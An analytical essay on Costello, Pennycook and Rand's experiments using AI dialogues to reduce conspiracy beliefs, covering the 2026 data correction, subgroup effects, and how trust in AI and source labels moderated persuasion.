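# Who changed their minds in Costello, Pennycook and Rand's AI dialogues about conspiracy theories

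## What did the experiments do, and do their results stand after the correction?

A conspiracy theory explains an important event as the secret, malevolent work of powerful people. Psychologists have long treated belief in such theories as a textbook example of a belief that evidence cannot change. One popular account holds that people believe these theories because doing so meets a psychological need, such as for certainty or control, and that someone who in some sense wants to believe will find a way around any counterevidence.

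In September 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand, three researchers at US universities, published evidence against that account in *Science*. For their paper, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, they had survey-takers talk with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, about a conspiracy theory they believed. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the drop was still there two months later. The researchers also reported that the conversations worked across many kinds of theories and people, including people with deeply entrenched beliefs. The average alone isn't enough to establish this, because the same drop could occur if everyone's belief fell a little or if a minority's fell a great deal while the firmest believers didn't change their minds.

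### One session

Study 1 ran over four days in January 2024. Participants came from CloudResearch Connect, an online pool of paid survey-takers, with quotas to match the US census on age, gender, race and ethnicity. A short writing task screened out people who could not or would not answer open-ended questions. The rest rated the 15 well-known conspiracy theories in the Belief in Conspiracy Theories Inventory (BCTI) and answered questions about themselves and their attitudes to AI.

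Each participant then named, in their own words, a conspiracy theory they found credible. On the next page they described the evidence or events that had led them to it. The survey software passed these answers to GPT-4 Turbo, which condensed the theory into one sentence, and the participant rated that sentence from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). This theory is the participant's focal conspiracy, and this first rating is their prior belief. Costello and colleagues asked an open question because two people who believe the same theory may believe it on quite different evidence, in which case a standard rebuttal will fail to address the evidence of at least one of them.

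Study 1 randomly assigned about 60% of participants to a debunking dialogue and 40% to a control dialogue. Both groups knew they were talking to an AI. In the debunking dialogue, the model received the participant's conspiracy theory, their reasons for believing it and their prior level of belief. Its instructions were to "very effectively persuade" them out of the theory in simple language, and it had no internet access. The dialogue lasted three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average. In the control dialogue, the model talked for the same number of rounds about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats or dogs make better pets. Everyone then rated the same sentence again.

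Eight minutes is short, but the model's messages often ran to several paragraphs. In *Debunkbot Analysis*, Dollman (2025) found that on debunkbot.com, a public version of the tool, most of the model's messages were over 400 words long and most of the visitors' replies were under 50. If the experiments were similar, the dialogue was closer to a series of tailored essays with brief replies. The essays seem to have been accurate. Costello and colleagues hired a professional fact-checker, who rated 127 of 128 claims from representative conversations as true and the other as misleading. About 1% of participants named a true theory, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's programme of mind-control experiments. Their belief did not fall detectably, but the group was so small that this estimate is very rough.

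Study 2 ran in two waves in February and March 2024 and left out the BCTI. In Study 1, 72% of participants had named a conspiracy theory they believed, more than expected from earlier surveys, and reading the BCTI's 15 theories may have suggested some of them to participants. Without the list, the share was 65%. Costello and colleagues also disabled pasting to make it harder for participants to have a chatbot write their answers.

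### What happened to belief

In the results published in 2024, belief in the focal conspiracy fell by 16.8 points more after the debunking dialogue than after the control dialogue in Study 1 (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). This difference, the treatment effect, was 12.3 points in Study 2 (10.1 to 14.7) and 11.0 points (5.9 to 16.1) in a supplementary experiment on Lucid, a supplier whose respondents pay less attention to surveys.

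The famous 20% is the average fall in belief in the debunking group, as a percentage of that group's average belief at the start. The fall was 21.4% in Study 1 and 19.4% in Study 2, compared with 1.0% and 2.9% in the control groups. Readers can easily mistake the 20% for the share of people who stopped believing, which is a separate number.

These effects are large for this field, at 1.15 and 0.79 standard deviations. Costello and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 273 earlier results with an average of 0.16, though much of that work had a different aim, such as making people resistant to theories they did not yet believe.

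### The cut-off at 50 and the need for a control group

The main analysis excluded everyone whose prior belief was below 50 because it was meant to test whether believers can change their minds, and a person who rates a theory at 30 already thinks it probably false. Dollman objects that the cutoff of 50 is arbitrary, since a fall from 40 to 20 halves a person's belief just as a fall from 80 to 40 does. This is a fair point about measurement, but the disputed claim is about believers, not people who already doubted the theory.

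The cut-off does introduce a statistical problem, regression to the mean. A rating reflects partly what a person thinks and partly chance, such as their mood, a careless movement of the slider or a vague sense of what "70" means. Someone whose belief hovers around 48 enters the analysis if they happen to mark 55 but not if they mark 42. The analysis therefore includes too many people whose first rating was high by chance. Their second rating will tend to be lower whatever happens in between, and the cut-off excludes the people whose ratings would have drifted upwards to balance them. Without a control group, this drift would look like persuasion.

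Participants in the control dialogue passed the same cut-off, so their scores have the same drift. Subtracting their fall in belief from the debunking group's fall removes this drift, which is small. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) repeated the experiment with a newer model, GPT-5.2, and the same entry rule. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the debunking dialogue and by 1.4 after the control dialogue, so drift could account for about a tenth of the raw change. In the control group, the change also stayed close to zero across the range of prior belief.

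The debunkbot.com data have no such safeguard. Dollman found that 61% of the visitors he analysed ended less certain of their theory, but they had chosen to come to the site, and none had a control dialogue. He also noticed that the site's slider starts at 50, so a visitor who leaves it untouched both times is recorded as uncertain and unchanged. If the experiments used the same slider, such careless participants would have made the treatment effect look slightly smaller than it was.

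### The correction

In June 2026 Science attached an editorial expression of concern to the paper. Such a notice warns readers that the journal is checking a published article; it is neither a correction nor a retraction. Phelan gave the reasons in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, on behalf of the journal's publisher, the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The authors had learned of problems that made it hard to reproduce some of the paper's exact values from the public dataset. They investigated and found that the screening rules in the manuscript did not match those in the analysis code, and that an error in merging code had added rows to the public dataset that did not belong there.

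Costello, Pennycook and Rand's own version of the paper shows traces of the screening problem. The abstract gives 2,190 participants, but the methods section gives 774 for Study 1 and 1,553 for Study 2, a total of 2,327. For Study 1, subtracting every exclusion in the methods section from the 1,190 people who began leaves 753, not 774. For Study 2, the researchers write that they excluded people who found the AI's summary of their theory inaccurate, but their calculation of the 1,553 total doesn't subtract these people.

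Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) posted a corrected dataset on 29 September 2026 in *Data from*, the paper's record in the public archive Dryad. It has 748 screened participants in Study 1 and 1,346 in Study 2. Of these, 2,044 rated their belief both before and after the conversation and entered the primary analyses, about 7% fewer than the 2,190 in the original abstract. The abstract in the record still gives the reduction in belief as about 20%. The corrected analysis uses ordinary standard errors, as the original code did, although the paper describes robust ones. This choice affects the width of the confidence intervals but not the estimates.

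The Dryad files include corrected results for separate types of conspiracy theory, but the record's description doesn't give a corrected overall treatment effect for either study. The summary table and detailed list of changes are in a companion package on another archive, Zenodo. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues provide a close substitute by re-estimating the treatment effect in both 2024 experiments for a participant with average trust in AI.

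| Experiment | Participants | Treatment effect in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, as published in 2024 (Costello and colleagues) | 774 | 16.8 (13.8 to 19.7) |
| Study 1, re-estimated in 2026 (Costello and colleagues) | 753 | 17.0 (14.5 to 19.6) |
| Study 2, as published in 2024 (Costello and colleagues) | 1,553 | 12.3 (10.1 to 14.7) |
| Study 2, re-estimated in 2026 (Costello and colleagues) | 1,302 | 12.8 (10.9 to 14.8) |
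| New experiment with GPT-5.2 (Costello and colleagues) | 539 | 13.2 (10.5 to 16.0) |

The re-estimates are based on 753 people, five more than the corrected Study 1 contains, so they cannot come from exactly the corrected sample. But the samples are close in size, and neither estimate changed by much more than half a point.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand say their conclusions hold. According to Phelan, they told Science that the corrected results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, Costello says, "None of the findings or conclusions will change." Science was still evaluating the new analysis at that point. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published a correction notice or withdrawn its concern, so the paper's formal status is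 unresolved.

Experiments with new participants provide better evidence, because the merging error in the original data cannot affect them. The GPT-5.2 experiment is one, though the same three authors ran it. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist who was not involved in the original work, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. The article gives no sample sizes or effects for these experiments, so they support the finding but are little help in estimating the size of the effect.

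All this makes it very unlikely that bad data produced the average effect. The subgroup figures from 2024 deserve more caution, because adding or dropping a couple of hundred people barely moves an average across two thousand but could matter a good deal in a group of a hundred.

### Same direction, same size

To ask whom the conversations moved is to ask about moderators. A moderator is a characteristic, such as trust in AI, with which the size of the treatment effect varies. In its simplest form the analysis fits an equation to everyone's change in belief:

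fall in belief = a + b × T + c × M + d × (T × M)

T is 1 for people in the debunking dialogue and 0 for people in the control dialogue, and M is a person's score on the possible moderator. (The actual models also adjust for prior belief.) The treatment effect for a person with score M is b + d × M. The interaction coefficient, d, is how much the effect changes with each one-point increase in M.

"It worked for everyone" can mean that every group's belief fell relative to control, so that b + d × M is above zero for every score that occurs, or that every group's belief fell by the same amount, so that d is zero. An effect of 18 points at one end of a scale and 6 at the other fits the first meaning but not the second. Costello and colleagues claimed only the first in their 2024 paper. They estimated a reduction in every subgroup they modelled, and in the same analysis found that the reductions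 differed significantly in size. Even the first claim is about group averages, so a group whose belief fell by 6 points on average may include many people whose belief did not change and some whose belief grew stronger.

Small samples make the claim about size hard to test. Suppose the effect is 15 points in one group and 9 in another, each with a standard error of 3. The difference is 6 points with a standard error of about 4.2, which gives an interval from roughly −2 to 14. This difference is not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the treatment worked equally well in both groups, because the data are as compatible with a gap of 12 points as with no gap.

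In their 2026 work, Costello and colleagues found that the effect of the GPT-5.2 dialogue did not differ significantly from one conspiracy theory to another (p = 0.27). They acknowledge that this does not show equal effects, and some theories had as few as eight people in the debunking group. Evidence of equal effects would need an interval around the difference that is narrow and includes zero.

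## Did strongly committed believers change their minds?

The boldest claim in the 2024 study is about people with deeply entrenched beliefs. Someone can be certain that Lee Harvey Oswald had accomplices without caring much about it, while someone only fairly confident that fraud decided the 2020 US presidential election may still build much of their politics on that belief. Costello and colleagues therefore measured commitment by prior belief, belief importance (how much the focal conspiracy matters to a person's view of the world) and general conspiracy mindset (a person's average belief in the 15 theories of the BCTI). These measures overlap only partly. In the later experiment with GPT-5.2, prior belief and importance correlated at 0.41.

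### How sure people were

Most participants were confident before the dialogues, with average belief at about 84 in Study 1 and 81 in Study 2. The average treatment effect is therefore largely an effect on firm believers rather than on people near 50.

Costello and colleagues fitted flexible curves because a straight line could miss a sudden drop in the effect among the most certain believers. The effect varied with prior belief (p = .022, as published in 2024) in what they call a U-shaped curve. They don't say whether people in the middle moved most or least, but they record falls in belief as negative numbers, so belief probably fell most in the middle of the range and less at either end. The curvature was slight, explaining an extra 0.2% of the variation in people's final ratings.

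Later results give little reason to think that certainty alone protects a belief. In 2026, Costello and colleagues reanalyzed both 2024 experiments and found no linear relationship between prior belief and the size of the dialogue's effect. The GPT-5.2 experiment showed none either. In Study 2, for example, the effect changed by −0.1 points for each standard deviation of prior belief (95% interval −2.0 to 1.8). A linear test would miss a U-shaped relationship, because the two halves of the curve cancel out. But the 2026 paper also splits participants into fifths by prior belief, and belief fell in every fifth, including the most certain.

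All 101 participants in the supplementary experiment on Lucid had the debunking dialogue, so the 11.0-point change is a raw fall in belief, not strictly a treatment effect. Among the 57 who started at 90 or above, belief fell by 12.3 points, though some of that is probably regression to the mean.

### How much the theory mattered to them

The theory's importance to the participant made a clearer difference. Just before the dialogue, Study 2 participants rated how important the theory was to their beliefs or their understanding of the world, from 0 (not at all) to 8 (extremely). The treatment effect shrank as importance rose (p = .025, as published in 2024). Among people who gave the highest rating, it was 5.84 points (95% interval 0.33 to 11.35), just under half of Study 2's average of 12.3. Study 1 didn't include the question.

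The effect was significant even in this group, as Costello and colleagues emphasise, but its size is very uncertain. The bottom of the interval is a third of a point, which is practically nothing, and the top is close to the average for everybody. These people's belief probably did fall, and probably by less than other people's. Even a fall of six points wouldn't change most of their minds, since someone who goes from 95 to 89 is still convinced.

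The paper also expresses the effect as 0.53 standard deviations, compared with 0.79 for Study 2 as a whole. The decline looks milder in these units than in points, probably because people who care a great deal about a theory nearly all start close to 100. Their first ratings vary less, so each point is a larger fraction of a standard deviation, which makes points the better guide.

The 2026 re-estimate of Study 2 gives stronger evidence for the trend. Costello and colleagues found that the effect fell by 3.1 points for each standard deviation increase in how important people rated their theory (1.2 to 5.0, p = .001). If a standard deviation is about 2.4 steps on the importance scale, as it was in the GPT-5.2 experiment, the effect would be roughly 17 points for people who rated their theory's importance at 0 and 7 points for those who rated it at 8.

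In the GPT-5.2 experiment, the effect was 9.8 points (5.2 to 14.4) among people who rated importance at 6 or higher and 14.7 (11.2 to 18.1) among everyone else. The interaction was not significant (p = .112), but the result is consistent with the earlier one. The estimated decline was 2.4 points per standard deviation of importance, close to the earlier 3.1, and the interval runs from a decline of 5.4 to an increase of 0.6. With the average effect held fixed, a decline of 5.4 would mean an effect of about 4 points for people at the top of the importance scale, and an increase of 0.6 would mean about 14. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a steep decline from no decline. This imprecision isn't surprising, since only 56 of the people who rated importance at 6 or higher were in the control group.

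Costello and colleagues also report a Bayes factor that favours no moderation by about four to one. This number depends heavily on the alternative hypothesis. Theirs allowed for slopes of up to about 40 points per standard deviation in either direction, three times the treatment effect, so the comparison will work against a modest real slope. Averaging the slopes from the two experiments, weighted by their precision, is simpler and gives a decline of about 2.9 points per standard deviation, with an interval from 1.3 to 4.5.

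The GPT-5.2 experiment provides further evidence that importance mattered. Among participants who read a single tailored message from the AI instead of having a conversation, the effect was 14.6 points for people one standard deviation below average importance and 6.7 points for people one standard deviation above (p = .004).

### People who believe almost everything

The 2024 paper's claim looks strongest at first for general conspiracy mindset, which did not significantly moderate the treatment effect (p = .108, as published in 2024). In Study 1, participants in the top tenth on this measure endorsed virtually all 15 theories, including a faked moon landing and a royal plot against Princess Diana. Their treatment effect was 9.07 points (2.7 to 15.4).

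That is a little over half of Study 1's average. A tenth of the sample is about 77 people, perhaps 30 of them in the control group, so even a large gap could fail to reach significance. The estimate also depends on the method. The same paper's machine-learning model gives a higher typical effect, 15.4 points, for the top twentieth, although one would expect this even more conspiratorial group to move less. A conspiratorial outlook therefore doesn't seem to make people unreachable, but it may still make some difference.

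### Political theories, and theories that friends share

Belief also fell for theories tied to a political identity, where more resistance might be expected. Costello and colleagues used software to group the focal conspiracies by content and found a significant fall in belief for 11 of the 12 common types. The effect was 10.6 points (5.5 to 15.7) for fraud in the 2020 election and 11.8 (7.0 to 16.6) for COVID-19, both as published in 2024. The effects did not differ significantly between types (p = .21), though fewer than 5% of participants, or roughly a hundred people, named election fraud. Both estimates are a few points below the average for the two studies combined, but that average is well inside both intervals.

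Giving up a theory may also be harder for someone whose friends and family all accept it, and some scholars think such beliefs are mainly signals of loyalty to a group. In the GPT-5.2 experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to indicate on a slider how many of the people close to them agreed with the theory, from none to all. In a linear fit, the dialogue's effect fell by 1.8 points for each standard deviation increase in this measure, with an interval from a 4.8-point fall to a 1.2-point rise. The effect was 7.3 points in the top quarter of participants, where nearly everyone close to them agreed.

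Costello, Pennycook and Rand argue that the dialogue worked even for the most socially embedded beliefs. It did, but the effect of 7.3 was little more than half the average in that experiment. The table shows the same pattern for the other measures.

| Most committed group | Effect in that group (95% interval) | Average in the same experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Importance rated 8 out of 8, Study 2 (as published in 2024) | 5.8 (0.3 to 11.4) | 12.3 |
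| Importance rated 6 to 8, GPT-5.2 experiment | 9.8 (5.2 to 14.4) | 13.2 |
| Top tenth in conspiracy mindset, Study 1 (as published in 2024) | 9.1 (2.7 to 15.4) | 16.8 |
| Top quarter in agreement among friends and family, GPT-5.2 experiment | 7.3 (about 3.0 to 11.6) | 13.2 |

All four estimates are below average, and all four intervals exclude zero. The estimates are not independent, because two come from the same experiment and people who rate a theory as important also tend to have friends who share it. Still, the results fit a change in the same direction as the average much better than a change of the same size.

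### Antisemitic conspiracy theories

Antisemitic conspiracy theories should be hard to talk people out of, because they are centuries old and bound up with prejudice and, for some people, with religion or ideology. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested the method on these theories in January 2025. Their team included all three researchers from the 2024 study. The Anti-Defamation League, a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, published their report, *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*.

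About 2,400 Americans rated six antisemitic theories, such as the claim that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. Half of them, 1,224 people, rated at least one theory above 50 and went on to the experiment. The procedure followed the 2024 study, using the theory each person had rated highest as the focal conspiracy, but the experiment had three randomly assigned conditions instead of two. One group had a debunking dialogue with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A second had a control dialogue about working from home. The third had the same control dialogue and then read a message saying that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that conspiracy theories are dangerous.

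The bare message contains a label and a warning but no counterevidence. It makes obvious what the researchers want to hear, so if people lower their ratings just to please the researchers, they should do it here too. Belief fell by 13.1 points more after the debunking dialogue than after the control dialogue (10.5 to 15.7), and by 9.3 points more than after the bare message (6.4 to 12.1). The label and warning therefore account for about 4 of the 13 points.

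Rabb and colleagues note that their average effect of 13.1 points is similar to the effects in the 2024 study, and infer that facts can weaken belief in these theories despite their deep roots and ties to prejudice. But the effect was smaller in the quarter of participants who believed most strongly across all six theories, and the evidence for this difference is borderline (p = .052). The effect was also smaller for people with a less favourable view of Jews, and the evidence for this is stronger (p = .001). Only 266 of the 1,224 participants rated Jews below 50 on a 0-100 scale of favourability, so the average mostly reflects people who believed an antisemitic theory but did not report disliking Jews.

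However, those 266 people's favourability towards Jews rose by 7.3 points more after the debunking dialogue than after the control dialogue (3.5 to 11.2). The sample as a whole showed no detectable change in favourability.

Five to six weeks later, 896 participants returned. Rabb and colleagues related each person's change in belief at follow-up to their immediate change, and estimated that 49% of the original change remained. In the debunking group, average belief fell from 82.3 to 67.4 after the dialogue and was back up to 70.3 at follow-up, so four-fifths of the raw fall remained. The 49% estimate is lower largely because the control group's belief also fell in the meantime. Random noise in the immediate ratings would lower it further. A direct comparison of the groups at follow-up still showed an effect on belief, but none on favourability among people who had started out unfavourable.

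### Do people hold on to these theories because they need them?

In their 2024 study, Costello, Pennycook and Rand set out to challenge the view that when a conspiracy theory meets a person's psychological needs, nobody can argue them out of it without first changing those needs. On this view, giving up the theory would upset the person's psychological balance and perhaps their standing in a group.

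Costello and colleagues propose that debunking had so often failed simply because the counterevidence wasn't good enough. Committed believers often know a great deal about their theory, much of it wrong, and can out-argue a sceptic who has read less. A language model can draw on enough information to answer almost any believer on the specifics.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from an experiment in Costello and colleagues' 2026 paper that changed the model's instructions. Belief fell by 10.9 points after the standard debunking dialogue, but by only 3.8 when they told the model to persuade people without using evidence or reasoning. In that version, the model used stories, analogies and appeals to empathy. A result from the 2024 study also fits this explanation. GPT-4 Turbo rated how plausible each Study 2 participant's theory was, and for the least plausible 30% the treatment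 effect was 16.3 points (11.4 to 21.2). For theories it rated as fairly plausible, the effect was 5.5 points and not distinguishable from zero (both as published in 2024). This is roughly what one would expect if evidence changes people's minds, since there is less evidence against a theory that is closer to the truth.

These results are enough to reject the strong form of the needs account, which says that facts are nearly useless against a belief that matters to someone. The interval excludes zero even in the group with the smallest effect, though only just, and the GPT-5.2 result for important beliefs excludes it comfortably. However, none of these experiments recruited active members of conspiracy groups, whose needs may be the strongest.

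A weaker version of the needs explanation could still be true. Needs might reduce how much people respond to evidence without blocking it. The dialogues would then have a smaller effect on people who care most about their theory, and they did. In 2024 Costello and colleagues conceded that their results don't rule out some role for needs and motivations, and this smaller effect is the main reason to take that possibility seriously.

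But the decline isn't much evidence for psychological needs either. People who care about a theory have probably read more about it and have more reasons for believing it, and three rounds of dialogue can answer only some of those reasons. An open-minded person in that position would also change their mind less. Importance is at best a rough proxy for psychological need, and because nobody can randomly assign it, anything correlated with it could explain the smaller effect.

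In the 2026 paper, among people who rated their theory as very important, belief fell by 8.0 points (5.8 to 10.3) in the versions of the dialogue that used evidence and by 1.6 points (−4.4 to 7.6) in the version without it. If needs such as certainty or control were the main obstacle for these people, appeals to feeling might be expected to work better than facts. However, only 33 of them had the dialogue without evidence, and Costello and colleagues had not designed it to meet those needs. A dialogue designed to meet them would test the needs account more fairly.

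## Did trust in AI or other personal traits decide who was persuaded?

Distrust of AI may also lead people to dismiss the counterevidence, even if their theory matters little to them. They may think chatbots are unreliable or suspect the companies behind them of having an agenda.

In their 2024 study, Costello and colleagues found that only trust in generative AI and trust in institutions consistently predicted a larger effect from the debunking dialogue. They used a single regression that also included age, race, gender, education, political orientation, political extremism, religiosity, and familiarity with and use of generative AI. It let the dialogue's effect vary with each trait and with the type of conspiracy theory. They tested the traits together, which helps because traits overlap. If younger people trust AI more, for example, a test of age alone would pick up some of the effect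 of trust.

The finding about trust in institutions is much weaker than the one about trust in AI. Participants rated their trust in AI before the conversation, but they answered the questions about institutions only in Study 2, and only after the conversation. Someone who has just given up the idea that the CIA killed Kennedy may trust the government a little more as a result. Trust would then be an effect of persuasion, even though it is used as a predictor in the regression. It's plausible that trust in institutions matters, since the AI often cites experts and official sources, but these data aren't enough to establish that it does.

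### How much difference did trust in AI make?

Participants rated how much they agreed with the statement "I generally trust new AI technologies like ChatGPT", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average rating was slightly above 4, the neutral point.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues combined the two 2024 experiments with the GPT-5.2 experiment, 2,594 people in all, and compared each debunking group with the control group from the same experiment. Each extra step of trust in AI added 2.13 points to the treatment effect (95% interval 1.09 to 3.16). The effect was 10.7 points (8.3 to 13.1) for people one standard deviation below average trust and 17.4 points for those one standard deviation above.

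The scale runs from 1 to 7, which is six steps. If the relation is linear, the effect should differ by 6 × 2.13 = 12.8 points between the people who trust AI least and those who trust it most. Since the average effect was 14.1 points, it would be about 7 points for someone who answers 1 and about 20 for someone who answers 7.

The 10.7-point estimate is for people with fairly mild distrust, because one standard deviation below average is about 2.6 on the scale, between "disagree" and "somewhat disagree". In Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024), Rand says the dialogue "still works even for people who strongly distrust AI". An effect of 7 points would support this, but it is only half the average effect.

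| Experiment (estimates from 2026) | Extra effect per step of trust (95% interval) | Effect at low trust | Effect at high trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 3.0 (1.5 to 4.5) | 12.3 | 21.7 |
| Study 2 | 2.0 (0.8 to 3.2) | 9.7 | 16.0 |
| GPT-5.2 experiment | 1.2 (−0.7 to 3.1) | 11.3 | 15.2 |

Low and high trust in the table mean one standard deviation below and above average. The slope shrinks from each experiment to the next, and in the newest one it is not distinguishable from zero. However, the three slopes don't differ significantly (p = .32), and the pooled slope of 2.13, which is the best guess for all three, is well within the interval for the GPT-5.2 experiment. Trust may matter less when a better model makes the argument, but these results don't establish that.

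### Did every kind of person move?

The regression estimates each trait's contribution separately and adds them up, so it would miss an effect that depends on a combination of traits, such as the dialogue failing only with older people who also distrust AI. To look for such combinations, Costello and colleagues used a causal forest, a machine-learning method for estimating how a treatment's effect differs between people.

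A causal forest consists of many decision trees. Each tree splits a random part of the sample in two by a trait, such as whether a person is over 50, using the split that best separates people with a large treatment effect from people with a small one. It then keeps splitting the resulting groups until they are small and the people in each have similar profiles. Each group contains people from both the debunking and the control dialogues, so comparing the changes in belief between these two sets of people estimates the effect for that profile.

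A single tree is unreliable, because the groups are small and slightly different data would have led to different splits. Costello and colleagues therefore grew 100,000 trees. The forest estimates the effect for one person by comparing debunking and control participants across the sample, giving the most weight to those most often grouped with that person.

The resulting estimates ranged from 6.56 to 20.54 points (all forest results are as published in 2024). For people with minimal trust in AI, they ranged from 6.7 to 13.6, with a median of 9.8. For people who rated their theory as extremely important, they ranged from 4.5 to 17.7, with a median of 9.7.

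Costello and colleagues describe the overall range as "implying that the treatment reduced belief for all subgroups". This claim is only about the direction of the effect, and the estimates fit it, although the largest is about three times the smallest. Costello didn't oversell the result to Axios either, saying "It's not a miracle cure" in *Chatbots can chip away at belief in conspiracy theories* (2024).

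Even the direction of the effect is less certain than the range suggests. The lowest figure is a point estimate, and the paper gives no confidence interval for it. A forest also bases each person's estimate partly on data from similar people, which tends to pull the estimate for an unusual profile towards the average. For people who rated their theory as extremely important, the forest's median estimate is 9.7 points, well above the 5.8 from the ordinary regression.

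The 4.5 points for some of these people is below the supposed minimum of 6.56, probably because the two figures come from different forests. Costello and colleagues trained one forest on each study and another on both together. None of this suggests that any group's belief rose, but the analysis could easily have missed a small group on whom the dialogue had no effect.

### Does it matter who people think they are talking to?

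The results on trust so far concern attitudes people already held before the dialogues. People who trust AI may also be more open to new information or more trusting in general, and either trait could explain why they changed their minds more. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly varying what participants believe about the source while keeping the arguments the same.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested this with 955 people from Lucid. About half discussed a conspiracy theory, and the rest discussed another poorly supported belief, such as a pseudoscientific claim. GPT-4o wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. They also varied whether the model wrote in a human-like tone. Belief in conspiracy theories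 fell by about 10 points, and neither the label nor the tone made a significant difference.

Boissin and colleagues also report a Bayes factor of about 518,000 to one in favour of no effect. The evidence for each term is much weaker, because this figure comes from testing six terms at once: the label, the tone and all their interactions. Spread evenly, it is about nine to one per term.

A rough calculation gives a range for the label's effect. The comparison between conspiracy theories and other beliefs had a margin of error of about 2.4 points, and the comparison between labels should have had a similar one. Since the p-value for the label was above 0.25, the confidence interval for its effect, averaged over both kinds of belief, can't have extended much beyond 4 points in either direction.

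The label was mild, though, because an expert doesn't have to be human. Only 45% of people in the expert group clearly wrote about their partner as a person, while 21% suspected an AI and the rest wrote too little to tell.

In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) used a more elaborate deception. Their 554 participants, from the US and the UK, had negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine and named a conspiracy theory about COVID-19. One group discussed the theory with an AI and knew it was one. A second group had the same kind of conversation but believed they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. To make this convincing, the researchers invented backstories, delayed the replies, added occasional spelling mistakes and ran the experiment only during office hours. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4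 wrote the replies to both groups.

Ballot and colleagues expected the AI label to help, partly because people might feel less judged by a machine, but the human label worked better. Compared with a control conversation, belief fell by 7.9 points with the AI label (5.4 to 10.4) and by 13.8 points with the human label (10.5 to 17.1). They conclude that the dialogues work despite people knowing that they are talking to an AI.

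Part of this gap may come from the people the researchers excluded. They dropped about a third of the human-label group, 87 participants, for doubting that they were talking to a human, and had no equivalent people to drop from the AI group. If suspicious people are harder to persuade, this makes the human label look more persuasive than it is.

If a third of the AI group were equally suspicious and didn't change their minds at all, belief among the other two-thirds must have fallen by about 10.4 points to produce the group's average drop of 7.1. That would shrink the gap between the labels from 5.9 points to about 2.5. For suspicion to explain the whole gap, the suspicious third would have had to become about 5 points more convinced of their theory, which seems unlikely.

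### What if people think the AI is biased?

In a third kind of experiment, everyone knew they were talking to an AI, but some people first read that it was biased against their side. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested this on 2,144 Americans. Participants had three rounds of dialogue with GPT-4.1 about economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves, rather than conspiracy theories. The model was instructed to persuade them of the view that most academic economists hold.

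Before the conversation, one group read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Another group read a stronger version, which added facts and a photograph linking OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to that party. Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The milder warning reduced this change by 23% (9% to 35%) and the stronger one by 28% (16% to 40%). Both reduced it more than a general notice that AI systems can be biased. People who read the stronger warning also wrote and argued more.

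The warnings barely changed people's general trust in AI chatbots, which fell by 0.10 standard deviations after the heavier warning. DiGiuseppe and Robison found no evidence that the warnings' effect depended on how much people had trusted AI beforehand. This suggests that the impression that the AI was on the other side mattered more than any loss of trust in the technology.

An experiment in *Just the Facts* fits this reading. Costello and colleagues told one group in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, and presented the conversation to another group as a debate. Belief fell by 9.1 points in the first group and 11.9 in the second, compared with 10.9 after the standard dialogue. Rand told Nieman Lab in 2024 that these versions "worked just as well", but that is slightly stronger than the data support, because each version had only about 130 participants. The interval for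 the advance warning includes a loss of more than half the effect, though the estimates give no sign of a large loss. Knowing that an AI will try to change your mind is also different from believing that it favours your opponents.

Perceived neutrality may also help explain why Boissin and colleagues found no effect of the label while Ballot and colleagues found a substantial one. The two teams compared the AI with different people. Many conspiracy theories accuse experts of lying, so an expert may seem no more neutral than a machine. A student or trainee has less authority but no obvious agenda. In Ballot and colleagues' experiment, people rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI, and those who saw their partner as more neutral changed their minds more. However, they gave these ratings after the conversation, so some may have called their partner neutral because they had come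 to agree.

Ballot and colleagues suggest two other explanations. People may pay closer attention to the source when the subject is their own health, and attitudes to chatbots may have become more negative by the time of their experiment. Their experiment's more convincing deception could also matter. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which of these explanations are right.

The disagreement is about how much the source strengthens or weakens the effect. In each of these experiments, the estimated effect under the least favourable description of the AI was more than half the effect under the most favourable one. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply defer to AI as an authority. It is also consistent with the results on measured trust, where the effect on people with the least trust in AI seems to be about half the average.

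### Were open-minded people easier to persuade?

If the dialogues work by presenting evidence, they should work better on people who are willing to revise their beliefs. Costello and colleagues tested this in 2026 with data from 623 participants in Study 1 who filled in a questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking, which measures, for example, whether people think their beliefs matter more than evidence against them. The treatment effect was 3.7 points larger for each additional standard deviation of open-mindedness (1.0 to 6.5). It was about 12 points for people one standard deviation below average and 20 for people one standard deviation above.

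Participants answered these questions about 12 days after the conversation, however, so someone who had changed their mind might have described themselves as more open-minded because of it. Costello and colleagues point out that open-mindedness was almost the same in the debunking and control groups, so the dialogue didn't raise it on average. That makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the average could stay the same if people who changed their minds came to see themselves as more open-minded and people who held firm came to see themselves as less so. The result may also be slightly inconsistent with the 2024 paper, which doesn't list open-minded thinking among the consistent moderators, although its supplement describes a Study 1 regression that included it alongside the other traits.

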